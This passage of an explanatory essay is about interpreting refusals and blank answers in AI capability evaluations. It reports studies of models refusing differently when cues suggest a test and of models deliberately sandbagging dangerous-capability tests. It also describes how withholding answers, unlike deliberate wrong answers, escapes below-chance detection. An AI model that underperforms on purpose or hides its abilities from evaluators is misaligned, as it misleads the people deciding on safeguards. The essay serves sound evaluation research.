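Which questions a model stops answering can also help explain why it declines. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions in an ordinary setting and gets 60 right, but answers only 50 in a test-like setting. If it got only 12 of the 40 dropped questions right in the ordinary setting, it has probably become more cautious about questions it would fail. If it got 38 of them right, it is withholding answers it can give, and doubt about those answers is a poor explanation. Sandbagging would fit, as would a safety policy that becomes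 stricter in tests, if the 40 questions share a sensitive topic.

To test whether a model declines because it is being tested, evaluators have to compare its refusals in two settings that are identical apart from the signs of a test. Fable 5.1's refusal rate on one LatchBio benchmark depended heavily on the harness, but a filter could produce a gap like that without any ability to recognise a test.

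### How refusal rates change

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, ran a comparison of this kind. They gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. Each request came after a short line describing the model as a helpful assistant, to which the researchers added one of four notes or nothing. The table shows how much each note raised the refusal rate, in percentage points:

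| Content of the note | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| This is a formal safety test with scored responses | +13.8 | +3.9 |
| The same information, as a configuration tag | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| A safety team reviews the logged responses | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| The company logs responses to improve the product | +2.5 | +0.4 |

The last two notes both mention logging, but only one mentions a safety team. Mentioning the team raised refusals of harmful requests by 4.6 points on average, with increases in all 24 combinations of model and language. The models were therefore reacting to the safety review and not just to being monitored.

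This is good evidence that signs of a test can change whether models refuse, but not that the models were following a strategy. A note about a safety review also implies that the reader wants caution, and models tend to follow hints in their prompts. Few real benchmarks contain such obvious signs of a test, so the effect may usually be smaller. The four models are also well behind the best current models, and Garg and colleagues ran them without step-by-step reasoning.

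On a capability test with 1,000 questions about hazardous subjects, a 13.8-point rise in the share of questions the model declines would leave 138 more unanswered. If the model could have answered 80% of those correctly, its overall accuracy would drop by 11 points. It would then look safer and less capable than it is in ordinary use.

Signs of a test can also make a model refuse less. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) uses 150 pairs of harmful tasks, one with a real name and one with an invented name, such as forging a transcript from Stanford University or from "Test University". QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, carried out 69.7% of the tasks with invented names and 36.2% of those with real ones. Two other models showed the same pattern, with 37.5% versus 20.1% and 20.8% versus 12.0%. But a forged transcript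 from a university that doesn't exist does little harm, so a model could sensibly treat the two tasks differently whether or not it is being tested.

Abdelnabi and Salem also strengthened or weakened the models' internal activity associated with recognising a test. Strengthening it made all three models carry out more of the harmful tasks. Weakening it lowered QwQ's compliance rate on the tasks with real names from 36.2% to 28.8%, but raised Qwen3's from 20.1% to 41.8%. Since Qwen3 became more compliant either way, the changes probably affected more than its recognition of tests. An evaluator can't correct for these effects by adding or subtracting a standard number of refusals.

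### Can an evaluator read the reason?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some mention that they might be in a test. Zhuang and Aranguri (*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, 2026) examined nearly 27,000 responses from Qwen3-32B to 55 harmful requests, chosen because they prompted many such remarks. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning mentioned no test, 42.6% when it mentioned a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it mentioned a test of its safety.

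These figures don't show that the remarks caused the refusals, because a blatantly harmful request may produce both. When each request gets equal weight, the gap in refusal rates between responses that mention a safety test and responses that mention no test narrows from 45 points to 35, so the mix of requests explains part of the gap.

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tested the link more directly in QwQ-32B. They identified the neurons whose activity changed most when the model's reasoning mentioned a test, and held that activity at its normal level. The model then almost stopped mentioning tests and refused less often, even in runs where it had not mentioned a test. The loss of these mentions explained only 4–10% of the fall in refusals, while about half came from the neurons' direct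 contribution to refusing. Recognising a test and refusing a request therefore rely on some of the same neurons in this model, so an experiment that suppresses one will also affect the other.

A model's failure to mention a test is also weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that internal activity in six open models distinguished test questions from ordinary conversation better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a set of test questions contained no sign that it had recognised a test. The internal signal correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether a response contained such a sign. Comparing a model's answers across settings avoids this problem because it relies on the model's behaviour rather than the reason it gives.

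### What is known about sandbagging

Models can underperform when they have a reason to. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Kimi K2.6 data-analysis questions that it had already answered correctly. Its instructions favoured a low score on dangerous-capability tests. The model deliberately submitted wrong answers to 43% of the questions when a note presented them as part of such a test, and to none without the note. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), testers could not reliably tell models trained to underperform from harmless ones.

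There is much less evidence that models do this unprompted. Haroen and colleagues first looked for a related form of deception, in which a model behaves well only because it suspects oversight. They found no sign of it in 13 open models, but they tested only a few simple scenarios and none of the leading closed models.

Most sandbagging studies look for wrong answers rather than missing ones. Taylor and colleagues measured underperformance by accuracy. Haroen and colleagues counted a question as sandbagged only if the model submitted a wrong answer and a second model judged the error deliberate, and they excluded runs with no answer. Excluding those runs is reasonable when a run can end for many reasons unrelated to sandbagging, but a model that withheld its answers would not have shown up in the results. Withholding answers could work well for such a model, since many tests allow it and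 penalties for wrong answers don't apply.

### The below-chance test

Clinical psychologists have long dealt with people who may be faking poor memory, for example to support an injury claim. One of their methods uses forced-choice questions, which the person must answer every time. On 100 questions with two options each, someone who remembers nothing will get about 50 right by guessing, and has less than a 1 in 500 chance of getting 35 or fewer. A person who scores that low almost certainly recognised many of the right answers and avoided them.

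A score significantly below chance is strong evidence of faking, but a higher score doesn't rule it out, because few people who fake score that low. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the method on three small open models told to underperform. The questions had ten options, so chance was 10%. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below that, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

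Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama 3 8B, followed it by favouring letters in the middle of the list, choosing E or F 58% of the time. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by almost 33 points, so it was answering badly without avoiding the right answers. The other two could avoid them when given a more precise instruction. One scored as low as 2.4% when told to pick the least likely option.

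Cacioli suggests looking for a shift in the letters a model chooses. This method would have caught Llama easily, but it requires an honest set of answers for comparison. A stronger model might also avoid right answers based on their content, and then the below-chance test could work.

It cannot detect silence, though. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 two-option questions, knows 60 of the answers and would have to guess the other 40. The last row of the table is a second model that knows nothing:

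| Behaviour | Answered | Right | Answered-only accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers honestly | 100 | 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Picks the wrong option when it knows the right one | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| Leaves the 60 it knows blank | 40 | 20 | 50% | 20% |
| Knows nothing and refuses 60 at random | 40 | 20 | 50% | 20% |

Deliberate errors are detectable because 20 correct answers out of 100 is far below chance. If the model leaves those questions blank instead, its remaining answers look like guesses. Counting blanks as wrong lowers its score to 20% again, but a model that knows nothing can also score 20% by leaving questions blank, so a score below chance no longer shows that a model knows the answers. Cacioli scored refusals first as missing and then as wrong, and found no results below chance either way.

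### Lessons from a Chimp

Some researchers doubt that the evidence for strategic behaviour is as strong as claimed. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Early reports of the ape research relied on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

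Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming. They say that many claims rest on anecdotes, and that studies often lack hypotheses, control conditions and a clear theory of what would count as scheming. They also say that researchers describe results in terms of beliefs and intentions that the evidence doesn't establish. On sandbagging, they point out that an experiment that instructs or trains a model to underperform can't rule out the ordinary explanation that models follow instructions.

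That objection applies to Kimi K2.6's deliberate errors. The comparison without the note shows that the model changed its behaviour in response to the supposed test, but it had been instructed to do so. Haroen and colleagues acknowledge this, and use such models as stand-ins for a kind of model they couldn't find occurring naturally.

Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the reply that the ability to scheme is dangerous whether or not a model is inclined to use it. They accept that there is a risk but consider it much smaller, because you can tell a fully compliant model what to do. This is only partly reassuring for test scores, since the person giving the instructions may want a low score. Summerfield and colleagues also grant that their analogy with chimpanzee research is imperfect, because chimpanzees weren't improving every few months. Waiting for every possible control therefore has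 a drawback in AI research that it didn't have in chimpanzee research.

For an evaluator looking at blanks, the practical lesson is to rule out ordinary explanations, such as a provider's filter, before suspecting a strategy.

### What a sceptic should infer from silence

Economists have studied a similar problem with sellers who can disclose or withhold what they know about a product. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that buyers can infer from a seller's silence that the withheld information is unfavorable.

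Suppose the quality of goods is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each seller knows the quality of its own goods and can prove it with a certificate that nobody can forge. If buyers assume that goods without a certificate average 50, every seller above 50 will show one. The rest then average 25, so the sellers above 25 show theirs too. This continues until only the sellers with the very worst goods have any reason not to show a certificate, so a sceptical buyer is right to assume the worst about goods without one.

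Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed why this can fail. Some people are silent because they have nothing to disclose, and they can't prove it. Suppose a quarter of the sellers never had their goods tested. Sellers with bad results can now hide among them. If *q* is the share of untested sellers, those with results stay silent below a cutoff of

100 × √*q* ÷ (1 + √*q*)

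With *q* at 25%, the cutoff is about 33, which is the average quality of goods sold without a certificate. Half of the sellers are silent, and half of those are hiding a bad result. Buyers know these proportions but can't tell which silent sellers are hiding something.

In a dangerous-capability test, the bad result is a high score, and a refusal could hide ability but doesn't prove it. Following Grossman and Milgrom, a sceptic would assume that the model could have answered every question it refused, but their argument applies only to someone who knows the result, is free to reveal it and cares what others conclude. A filter that blocks a question before it reaches the model meets none of those conditions. Filters have blocked routine biology tasks and harmless logic puzzles, so innocent silence is common, and Dye's version of the argument, which allows for it, fits better.

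The theory applies more naturally to developers than to models. A developer may have tested a helpful-only model and know what it can do. If the developer publishes only a score from a test in which the model often refused, outsiders can't tell whether it never tested the helpful-only model or did and didn't like the result. A developer can have good reasons to keep details from the public, such as to avoid helping attackers, but it can still show the result to a trusted evaluator.

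Dye's formula also suggests that fewer sellers would hide bad results if fewer had no result to report, or if those with none could prove it more easily. If the share of untested sellers fell from 25% to 1%, the cutoff would drop from 33 to 9, and the share of all sellers hiding a bad result from 25% to 9%. For AI tests, developers could state which tests they had run, and evaluators could record whether a filter or the model itself had caused each blank answer.

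### When the owner benefits from the blanks

Even a model without goals of its own can abstain strategically if its owner wants it to. Abstention is normally a safety feature that sends uncertain cases to a person. But *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) shows that a dishonest owner can make a model report low confidence in cases it can judge well, while its underlying predictions stay accurate. A lender, for instance, could use this to turn away applicants from one district while telling them that the system's confidence was too low.

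One defence compares the model's confidence with its accuracy on cases with known answers. If a model reports 55% confidence on one group of cases but answers 95% of them correctly, its confidence is far too low. A cryptographic proof shows the auditor that the confidence scores come from the model in use, without revealing how the model works.

The check can miss the problem if the reference set contains few cases of the affected kind. It also can't establish intent, since a badly calibrated model may be underconfident by accident. Finally, the auditor needs the prediction and confidence score behind each abstention, which a chatbot that replies only "I can't help with that" doesn't provide.

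Developers can have a similar motive in capability tests. If a score above some threshold would require a company to add expensive safeguards, the company benefits when evaluators count refusals as failures. But having a motive is not evidence that a developer has acted on it. Anthropic, for example, openly reported the biology abilities that Fable 5's filters kept out of some test scores.

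## What can be concluded without guessing the missing answers?

An evaluator who can't tell why a model left questions blank can still use the number of blanks to limit the range of scores it could have gotten by answering every question. For example, if a model leaves 50 of 1,000 questions blank, answering them could raise its score by at most five percentage points.

### Counting every question

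Survey researchers keep the same kind of count when people don't answer the phone or refuse to talk. Their standard scheme is in *Standard Definitions* (2023), published by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). AAPOR committees had reviewed more than two dozen earlier schemes and found no two exactly alike. The AAPOR scheme gives each person or address in the sample exactly one final code under one of four headings: interviewed, eligible but not interviewed, eligibility unknown, or not eligible. The counts under these headings therefore always add up to the whole sample.

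More detailed codes record why an interview is missing. There are separate codes for a refusal by the person sampled, a refusal by someone else in the household, and a text message blocked by the phone carrier. AAPOR's *Standard Definitions for Establishment Surveys* (2025) is a separate guide for surveys of businesses and other organisations, which sets a precedent for adapting the scheme to new kinds of respondent.

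In a model test every question is eligible, and six codes are enough:

| Code | What happened | Nearest survey equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | The grader can score the reply | Complete interview |
| Partly refused | The model objects but still delivers something the grader can score | Partial interview |
| Abstained | The model says it doesn't know or isn't sure enough | Person unable to take part |
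| Refused | The model declines on policy grounds and delivers nothing to score | Refusal by the person sampled |
| Blocked | A filter stops the request or the reply | Message blocked by the carrier |
| Technical failure | The request times out or the reply is garbled | Fault on the phone line |

The last four are non-answers. Some of AAPOR's other rules also suit model evaluations. Researchers must decide before collecting data what share of the questions a person must answer for an interview to count as complete (more than 80%, say) or partial. An evaluator could likewise decide in advance how to code "I don't know, but perhaps Ginet". If a person refuses and later calls go unanswered, the final code is still a refusal. Similarly, if a model refuses a question and then times out on a later attempt, the question should stay under "refused".

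AAPOR's rule on substitutes would have cleared up some of the confusion over fallback models. If a household refuses, nobody is home at the first substitute address and the second gives an interview, the records must show a refusal, a non-contact and an interview. Similarly, when a filter blocks a question for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 answers it instead, the records should show a block for Fable 5 and an answer for Opus 4.8.

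AAPOR also defines six response rates, from a minimum to a maximum, which differ in how they treat partial interviews and people whose eligibility is unknown. It doesn't accept a report that gives only "the response rate", because the reader needs to know which one was used.

The JudgeSense study of AI judges, by Bellibatlu and colleagues, shows why it matters to record declined requests separately from uninterpretable replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received 1,000 requests to say which of two medical passages was more relevant to a query. It gave 583 verdicts, the provider flagged 249 requests as declined, and the software couldn't interpret the other 168 replies. An evaluator who combined the last two groups would report that the model failed to follow the answer format 41.7% of the time. The correct figure is 168 of the 751 requests it attempted, or 22.4%.

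Each provider words its refusal flags differently, so a program that recognised only Anthropic's wording would count no refusals for Google's models, however many there were. The flags also miss some refusals. If a model declined in its own words and the provider didn't flag it, the study's definitions would class the reply as garbled.

### The lowest and highest possible scores

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, describes an approach to missing data that the economist first published in 1989. It starts by assuming nothing about the missing values except that they lie within the possible range. For a test, that means that the share of skipped questions the model would have got right, called *m* above, is somewhere between 0 and 100%. Putting those two extremes into the identity for full-answer accuracy gives

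correct ÷ all questions ≤ full-answer accuracy ≤ (correct + unanswered) ÷ all questions

The lower bound is overall accuracy. The distance between the bounds is the share of questions left unanswered.

| | Right | Unanswered | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 320 | 600 | 32% | 92% |
| Model B | 570 | 50 | 57% | 62% |

Model A could be 35 points better than Model B or 30 points worse. The test therefore doesn't establish which is more capable, although ranking them by any of the usual scores would put one ahead.

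Every score in a model's range is consistent with its results, so nobody can narrow the range without more information or an assumption. A longer test wouldn't narrow it if the model skipped the same share of questions. If the questions are a random sample from a larger bank, the 32% has a margin of error of about three points, and a test of 100,000 questions would cut that to about 0.3 points. But if the model still skipped 60% of them, the bounds would still be 60 points apart. Manski calls this an identification problem, distinguishes it from statistical imprecision, and argues that it is often the larger problem.

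The same arithmetic applies to the real results described earlier. On MedQA, Fable 5's full-answer accuracy was between 79.7% and 97.2%. The three other models scored 94% to 96%, so Fable 5 could have been the best or the worst of the four. The range is 9.4% to 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol's first run on Cybench, and 0.023 to almost exactly 1 for Fable 5.1 on EnigmaForge.

### Which bound to use

A claim that a model has a skill should rest on the lower bound. For example, the test wouldn't support a developer's claim that Model A can answer at least half of the questions, because A may be able to answer only 32%.

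A claim that a model lacks a dangerous skill should rest on the upper bound. The developer who promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores above 50% on a test of dangerous knowledge must apply them to Model B, because its lowest possible score is 57%. A model with 300 right answers and 100 blanks doesn't need them, because it can't score above 40%. Model A might or might not need them, because its possible scores fall on both sides of 50%.

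Under this rule, a model that refuses every question could never pass as safe, even if it knew nothing, because its upper bound would be 100%. The developer can usually fix this by turning off the filter or testing a helpful-only version, so it makes sense to hold the developer responsible for supplying the missing answers.

### The tipping point

Instead of guessing how many blanks a model would have got right, an evaluator can calculate how many it would need to get right for the conclusion to change:

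tipping point = (target score × all questions − correct answers) ÷ unanswered questions

Model A would need to get (500 − 320) ÷ 600, or 30%, of its blanks right to reach the 50% threshold. It is certain to beat Model B only if it gets more than 300 of the 600 right, or 50%, because B's highest possible total is 620. It is certain to lose only if it gets fewer than 250 right, or about 42%, because B's lowest possible total is 570.

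| Share of its blanks A would get right | Does A reach 50%? | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | No | Lower |
| 30% to 42% | Yes | Lower |
| 42% to 50% | Yes | Depends on B's blanks |
| Over 50% | Yes | Higher |

A reader can now judge whether the tipping point is plausible. If the questions have four options, blind guessing would get 25% of the blanks right, so A needs to do only slightly better than that to reach the safety threshold. A gets exactly 30% of the blanks right in the story where they are abstentions, which puts it at the threshold, and 90% in the story where they are refusals in its best subjects, which puts it far above.

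On MedQA, Fable 5 would have needed to answer about 82% of its 222 refused questions correctly to match a model scoring 94%, and about 93% to match one scoring 96%. Given how well the other models did on those questions, Fable 5 would quite plausibly have matched the weakest of the three, but it is harder to say whether it would have matched the strongest.

### Narrowing the range with an assumption

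Suppose an evaluator assumes that the unanswered questions are no easier for the model than the answered ones. Model A got 80% of its answered questions right, so it would get at most 80% of the others right, and its upper bound falls from 92% to 80%. Model B's falls from 62% to 60%. If the test has four options per question, the evaluator might also assume that each model would do at least as well as random guessing on the unanswered questions, which raises A's lower bound to 47% and B's to 58%. The two ranges still overlap, but A's is now 33 points wide instead of 60.

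The first assumption is reasonable for abstentions if the model tends to be more accurate when it is more confident. It can easily be false when a model refuses by topic, because the topic may be one of its strongest. In the refusal example, Model A's true score is 86%, above the supposed maximum of 80%. On a test of dangerous knowledge, that error would make the model look safer than it is.

With outcome codes, the evaluator can apply the assumption only where it is plausible. Suppose that 450 of A's blanks are refusals and 150 are abstentions. If the 80% limit applies only to the abstentions, the upper bound is (320 + 450 + 120) ÷ 1,000, or 89%. This is only three points below the 92% bound without the limit, but it doesn't depend on a doubtful claim about the refusals.

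Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility, meaning that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable. Assuming that answers are missing at random narrows the range the most, to a single figure. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment.

Repeated tests can also narrow the range. In Manski's example, data from three doctors put their patients' chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true chance is the same for all three groups, it must lie where the ranges overlap, between 50% and 60%, with the lower limit coming from the widest range.

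An evaluator could do the same with runs in several harnesses, each on a random sample from the same question bank, if the harness affects only what the model refuses and not how well the model performs. That is a strong assumption for agents, whose tools differ between harnesses. The results can sometimes show that the assumption is false. If one run gave a range of 20% to 40% and another gave 55% to 80%, both from large samples, no single score would fit both ranges.

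### Using an imperfect rating

Another way to narrow the range is to collect other information about every question, including the unanswered ones. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, developed a method for customer satisfaction scores. Many customers never leave a score, but the company still has a transcript of the conversation, which a language model can use to rate how well the conversation went. The rating may be inaccurate or biased, but the method requires that, among customers with the same true satisfaction, the rating is unrelated to whether they left a score. Chen and colleagues call such a rating a weak shadow variable.

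For Model A, the rating could come from a second AI model that reads each question and predicts whether A would get it right. Suppose it predicts success for 240 of the 320 questions A got right (75%) and 20 of the 80 it got wrong (25%). If the method's assumption holds, the same two percentages apply to the 600 unanswered questions. The number of those that A would have got right, *R*, then has to satisfy

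0.75 × *R* + 0.25 × (600 − *R*) = number of unanswered questions rated "likely right"

If the second model rates 240 of the unanswered questions "likely right", *R* is 180 and A's full-answer accuracy is 50%. If it rates 420 "likely right", *R* is 540 and the accuracy is 86%. The lower accuracy matches the abstention explanation and the higher accuracy matches the refusal explanation, so the ratings can distinguish the two even though about a quarter of them are wrong.

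The answer is a single figure here because each question has only two possible results, and any rating connected to the result is enough to separate them. With a five-point score and a yes-or-no rating, many combinations of missing scores would fit the ratings. The method then finds the lowest and highest possible averages among those combinations using linear programming, a standard technique for finding the smallest or largest value of a sum under fixed constraints.

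Chen and colleagues tested it on 3,300 Chinese customer-service conversations that human annotators had scored from 1 to 5. Language models playing the customers decided who would leave a score, and the researchers hid the other scores. The ratings narrowed the gap between the bounds on the average score from 2.05 points to 0.23, a reduction of 89%, even though their average correlations with the human scores were only 0.29 to 0.39. Asking whether the problem had been resolved worked better than asking for an overall rating. Because the missing scores were simulated, the experiment shows that the method can work, but not how often its assumption holds when real customers don't leave a score.

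The assumption can fail when a model refuses questions. A filter may block questions that contain words such as "pathogen", and the second model may rate those same questions as hard because of the same words. The rating would then overstate the difficulty of exactly the questions that are missing. Comparing questions within each topic would help, unless the model refused a whole topic, which would leave no answered questions to check the rating against.

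An evaluator can use the method to check how much such a failure would matter. Suppose that, among questions with the same true result, the odds of going unanswered for a given rating could differ from the overall odds by a factor of up to 1.2. In the abstention story, Model A's accuracy would then be between about 44% and 55%, so the evaluator could no longer say whether it reaches 50%. In the refusal story, it would be between about 81% and 92%, so the evaluator could still be sure that it does.

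### When the experiment itself changes what goes unanswered

JudgeSense shows what can go wrong when an evaluator drops unanswered items. To test whether an AI judge gives the same verdict when the instructions are reworded, Bellibatlu and colleagues gave the judge each item in two wordings and counted how often the verdicts agreed. Sonnet 4.5 declined some medical requests, Opus 4.7 declined 5.1% of the same prompts, and Haiku 4.5 declined none.

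Scoring only the pairs in which the judge answered both times can overstate its consistency, because the wording can affect whether the judge answers and therefore which pairs are scored. Suppose a judge gives the same verdict under both wordings on 80 of 100 items. On the other 20 it is easily swayed, and one of the wordings makes it decline. It would score 100% on the remaining pairs, even though the wording affected a fifth of the items. Counting a refusal as a verdict would be no better, since a judge that refused every item would also score 100%.

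The researchers checked whether the judges' scores differed only because each had answered different items. They rescored all three judges on the 187 of 250 items that all three had answered in both wordings, and no estimate moved by more than 0.008. Using the same items makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't measure how the judges would perform on the 63 items left out.

Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also gave worst-case bounds. For Sonnet, 130 pairs had no known result. Its agreement rate would be 48.6% if it had disagreed with itself on all of them, and 74.6% if it had agreed on all of them. The researchers accept that this range is wide, but prefer it to a single figure based on an assumption nobody can check.

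### Are wide bounds any use?

Some statisticians would disagree with that preference. Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954, but by 1977 Cochran thought it allowed for errors too large for the analysis to be useful. Manski says many researchers still believe only a single estimate is worth having.

One reply is that the range is wide because so many answers are missing. Horowitz and Manski (1995) point out that when people don't respond to a survey, giving a single figure usually requires untestable assumptions, while giving bounds doesn't. A developer and a critic who disagree about why Model A didn't answer some questions can still agree that its score is between 32% and 92%. If either offers a single figure, the other can ask which assumption it depends on.

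Wide bounds can also be enough to answer a question. Whatever we assume about the missing answers, Model B is above the 50% threshold, and a model with a range of 5% to 45% would be below it. A developer can still make a decision when the range includes the threshold. Manski recommends choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice in hindsight. Suppose that adding safeguards to Model A would cause a loss of 1 unit if they were unnecessary, and omitting them would cause a loss of 10 if they were needed. Adding them has the smaller worst-case regret, so by this rule the developer should add them. The developer doesn't need to know A's score or the odds that it is above 50%, but does have to state how large the loss from each mistake would be.

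Cochran's complaint is fair when nearly all the answers are missing. Fable 5 refused all 117 Cybench runs, so its possible range is 0% to 100%, the same as before the test. The only way to narrow that range is to obtain some of the missing answers. A follow-up that recovered half of them would halve the range.

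## When can the missing answers be estimated from the given ones?

An evaluator who makes some assumptions can use a model's results on the questions it answered to estimate how it would have done on the rest, which gives a single figure instead of a wide range.

Suppose half of Model A's 1,000 questions were on ordinary subjects and half on sensitive ones. A answered 350 of the ordinary questions and got 294 right (84%). It answered only 50 of the sensitive ones and got 26 right (52%). The totals are still 400 answers and 320 right, but the answered-only accuracy of 80% now looks too high for the whole test, because 350 of the 400 answers came from the half where A does better.

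### Weighting the answers

Inverse-probability weighting uses each answer to represent similar questions that went unanswered. Model A answered 70% of the ordinary questions, so each of those answers counts 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43, times. It answered 10% of the sensitive questions, so each of those answers counts ten times.

| Questions | Asked | Answered | Right | Weight | Right after weighting |
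|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 500 | 350 | 294 | 1.43 | 420 |
| Sensitive | 500 | 50 | 26 | 10 | 260 |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 320 | | 680 |

Estimated full-answer accuracy is 68%, 12 points below the answered-only figure. The estimate assumes that A would have been as accurate on the unanswered questions in each group as on the answered ones. On that assumption, A would have got 360 of the 600 unanswered questions right.

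That is 60% of the blanks. In the earlier stories about Model A, the true share was 30% if the blanks were abstentions and 90% if they were refusals in its best subjects. The weighted estimate would therefore be 18 points too high in the first story and 18 too low in the second. Weighting by topic removes only the error that comes from topic.

The estimate is also less precise than the unweighted 80%, with a margin of error of about seven points versus about four. One more right answer on a sensitive question would raise the estimate by one percentage point, compared with 0.14 points for an ordinary question. If A had answered only five sensitive questions, each would have counted 100 times, and one lucky guess could have moved the result by ten points.

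### The doubly robust estimator

Choe and colleagues developed a more flexible version for abstaining classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs such as images into categories and may decline to do so. They estimate the *counterfactual score*, which extends full-answer accuracy to other kinds of score. In one of their examples, a customer trying out a free image service that declines some pictures wants to know how good the paid version is, which never declines.

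Two conditions must hold. First, the answers must be missing at random given the whole input. Second, every input must have at least some minimum chance of being answered, a condition called positivity.

The method uses two helper models, both fitted to the test results. One predicts the score on each question, based on the questions that were answered. The other predicts the chance that the question gets an answer. Each question then contributes

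predicted score + (answered ÷ predicted chance of an answer) × (actual score − predicted score)

where "answered" is 1 for an answered question and 0 for a blank. The final estimate is the average of these contributions.

The first term is a predicted score for every question, answered or not. The second term corrects these predictions using their errors on the answered questions, with more weight on the kinds of question the model rarely answers. The second term is zero for an unanswered question, so the formula never needs the missing score.

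Statisticians call the estimator doubly robust because it works if either helper model is right. Here is what happens with Model A when one or both helpers ignore the difference between ordinary and sensitive questions:

| Predicted accuracy | Predicted chance of an answer | Sum of first terms | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% and 52% | 40% for all questions | 680 | 0 | 68% |
| 80% for all questions | 70% and 10% | 800 | −120 | 68% |
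| 80% for all questions | 40% for all questions | 800 | 0 | 80% |

In the second row, the first helper predicts 280 right answers among the 350 ordinary ones, but A got 294. Dividing the 14 extra by 0.7 adds 20 right answers to the estimate. The helper also predicts 40 right among the 50 sensitive ones, but A got 26. Dividing that shortfall of 14 by 0.1 subtracts 140. Together, these corrections make up for the helper's bad predictions. In the third row, both helpers are wrong and the estimate is back at 80%. When both are only slightly wrong, the combined error is usually small because their errors multiply rather than add.

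Choe and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where they knew the hidden answers. Two classifiers sorted 2,000 points by which side of a line they fell on, and each tended to abstain near its own dividing line, where it was least sure. Their true scores were 0.86 and 0.74, but their scores on only the points they answered were 0.86 and 0.81, so abstention hid more than half of the gap between them.

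They ran the simulation 1,000 times and checked how often a 95% interval for the difference between the classifiers missed the true value. A good interval should miss about 5% of the time.

| Type of helper model | Predicted scores alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Random forest | 64% | 14% | 5% |
| Combination of several methods | 91% | 3% | 5% |

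With the flexible helpers, only the doubly robust interval contained the true value both times. In the last row, it was also half as wide as the weighting interval (0.06 against 0.12). With linear helpers, it missed the true value every time because linear models couldn't capture the pattern of abstentions or the pattern of scores.

The second test used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Choe and colleagues could look up the predictions each classifier had withheld, so they knew the true difference in each comparison. The scores here reward accurate probabilities as well as right answers.

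| Comparison | True difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same classifier, confidence threshold of 80% or 50% | 0.000 | −0.005 to 0.018 |
| Same classifier, two rules for abstaining at random | 0.000 | −0.014 to 0.008 |
| Two different classifiers | −0.029 | −0.051 to −0.028 |

The method reached the correct verdict in all three comparisons, though only narrowly in the last. In the first, the more cautious version had scored 0.06 higher on the images it answered, and the method correctly attributed the difference to caution. But it succeeded partly by luck, because a fixed threshold breaks the positivity condition: images below the threshold never get an answer. Choe and colleagues explain that the two versions happened to decline similar images and to have similar hidden scores on them.

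### Do the conditions hold for language models?

Positivity fails whenever a model or filter refuses every question on a topic, as Fable 5.1 nearly did with LatchBio's pathogen tasks. If Model A had answered none of the 500 sensitive questions, the weight would be 500 ÷ 0, which is undefined, and there would be no answers to weight. A helper model might still produce a number by assuming that A is as good on sensitive questions as on ordinary ones. The software would then report 84% without warning that half of the results were guesses based on that assumption.

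A broad topic label can also hide a group of questions with no answers. Suppose that 100 of the sensitive questions are about plant viruses and 400 about human pathogens, and that all of A's 50 sensitive answers are about plant viruses. Weighting still gives 68%, but it assumes that A would do as well on human pathogens as on plant viruses. It would be better to estimate only the 600 questions in groups with some answers, which gives 472 right, and use worst-case bounds for the other 400. A's full-answer accuracy is then between 47% and 87%.

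The first condition is harder to judge. Choe and colleagues argue that independent test data guarantee it, but their proof assumes that the input determines the prediction. Chance may affect whether the model abstains, but not what it predicts. This assumption is reasonable for an ordinary image classifier, which computes the same probabilities each time it is given the same picture.

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so its reasoning can differ each time it gets the same question. That reasoning affects both the answer and whether the model gives it. Suppose Model A's reasoning on one question leads to the right answer in half of its attempts, and A gives that answer 90% of the time. When the answer is wrong, the reasoning often exposes a problem, and A gives the answer only 30% of the time. In 100 attempts, A would give 45 right answers and 15 wrong ones. Its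 answered-only accuracy is 75%, but its accuracy would be only 50% if it always answered.

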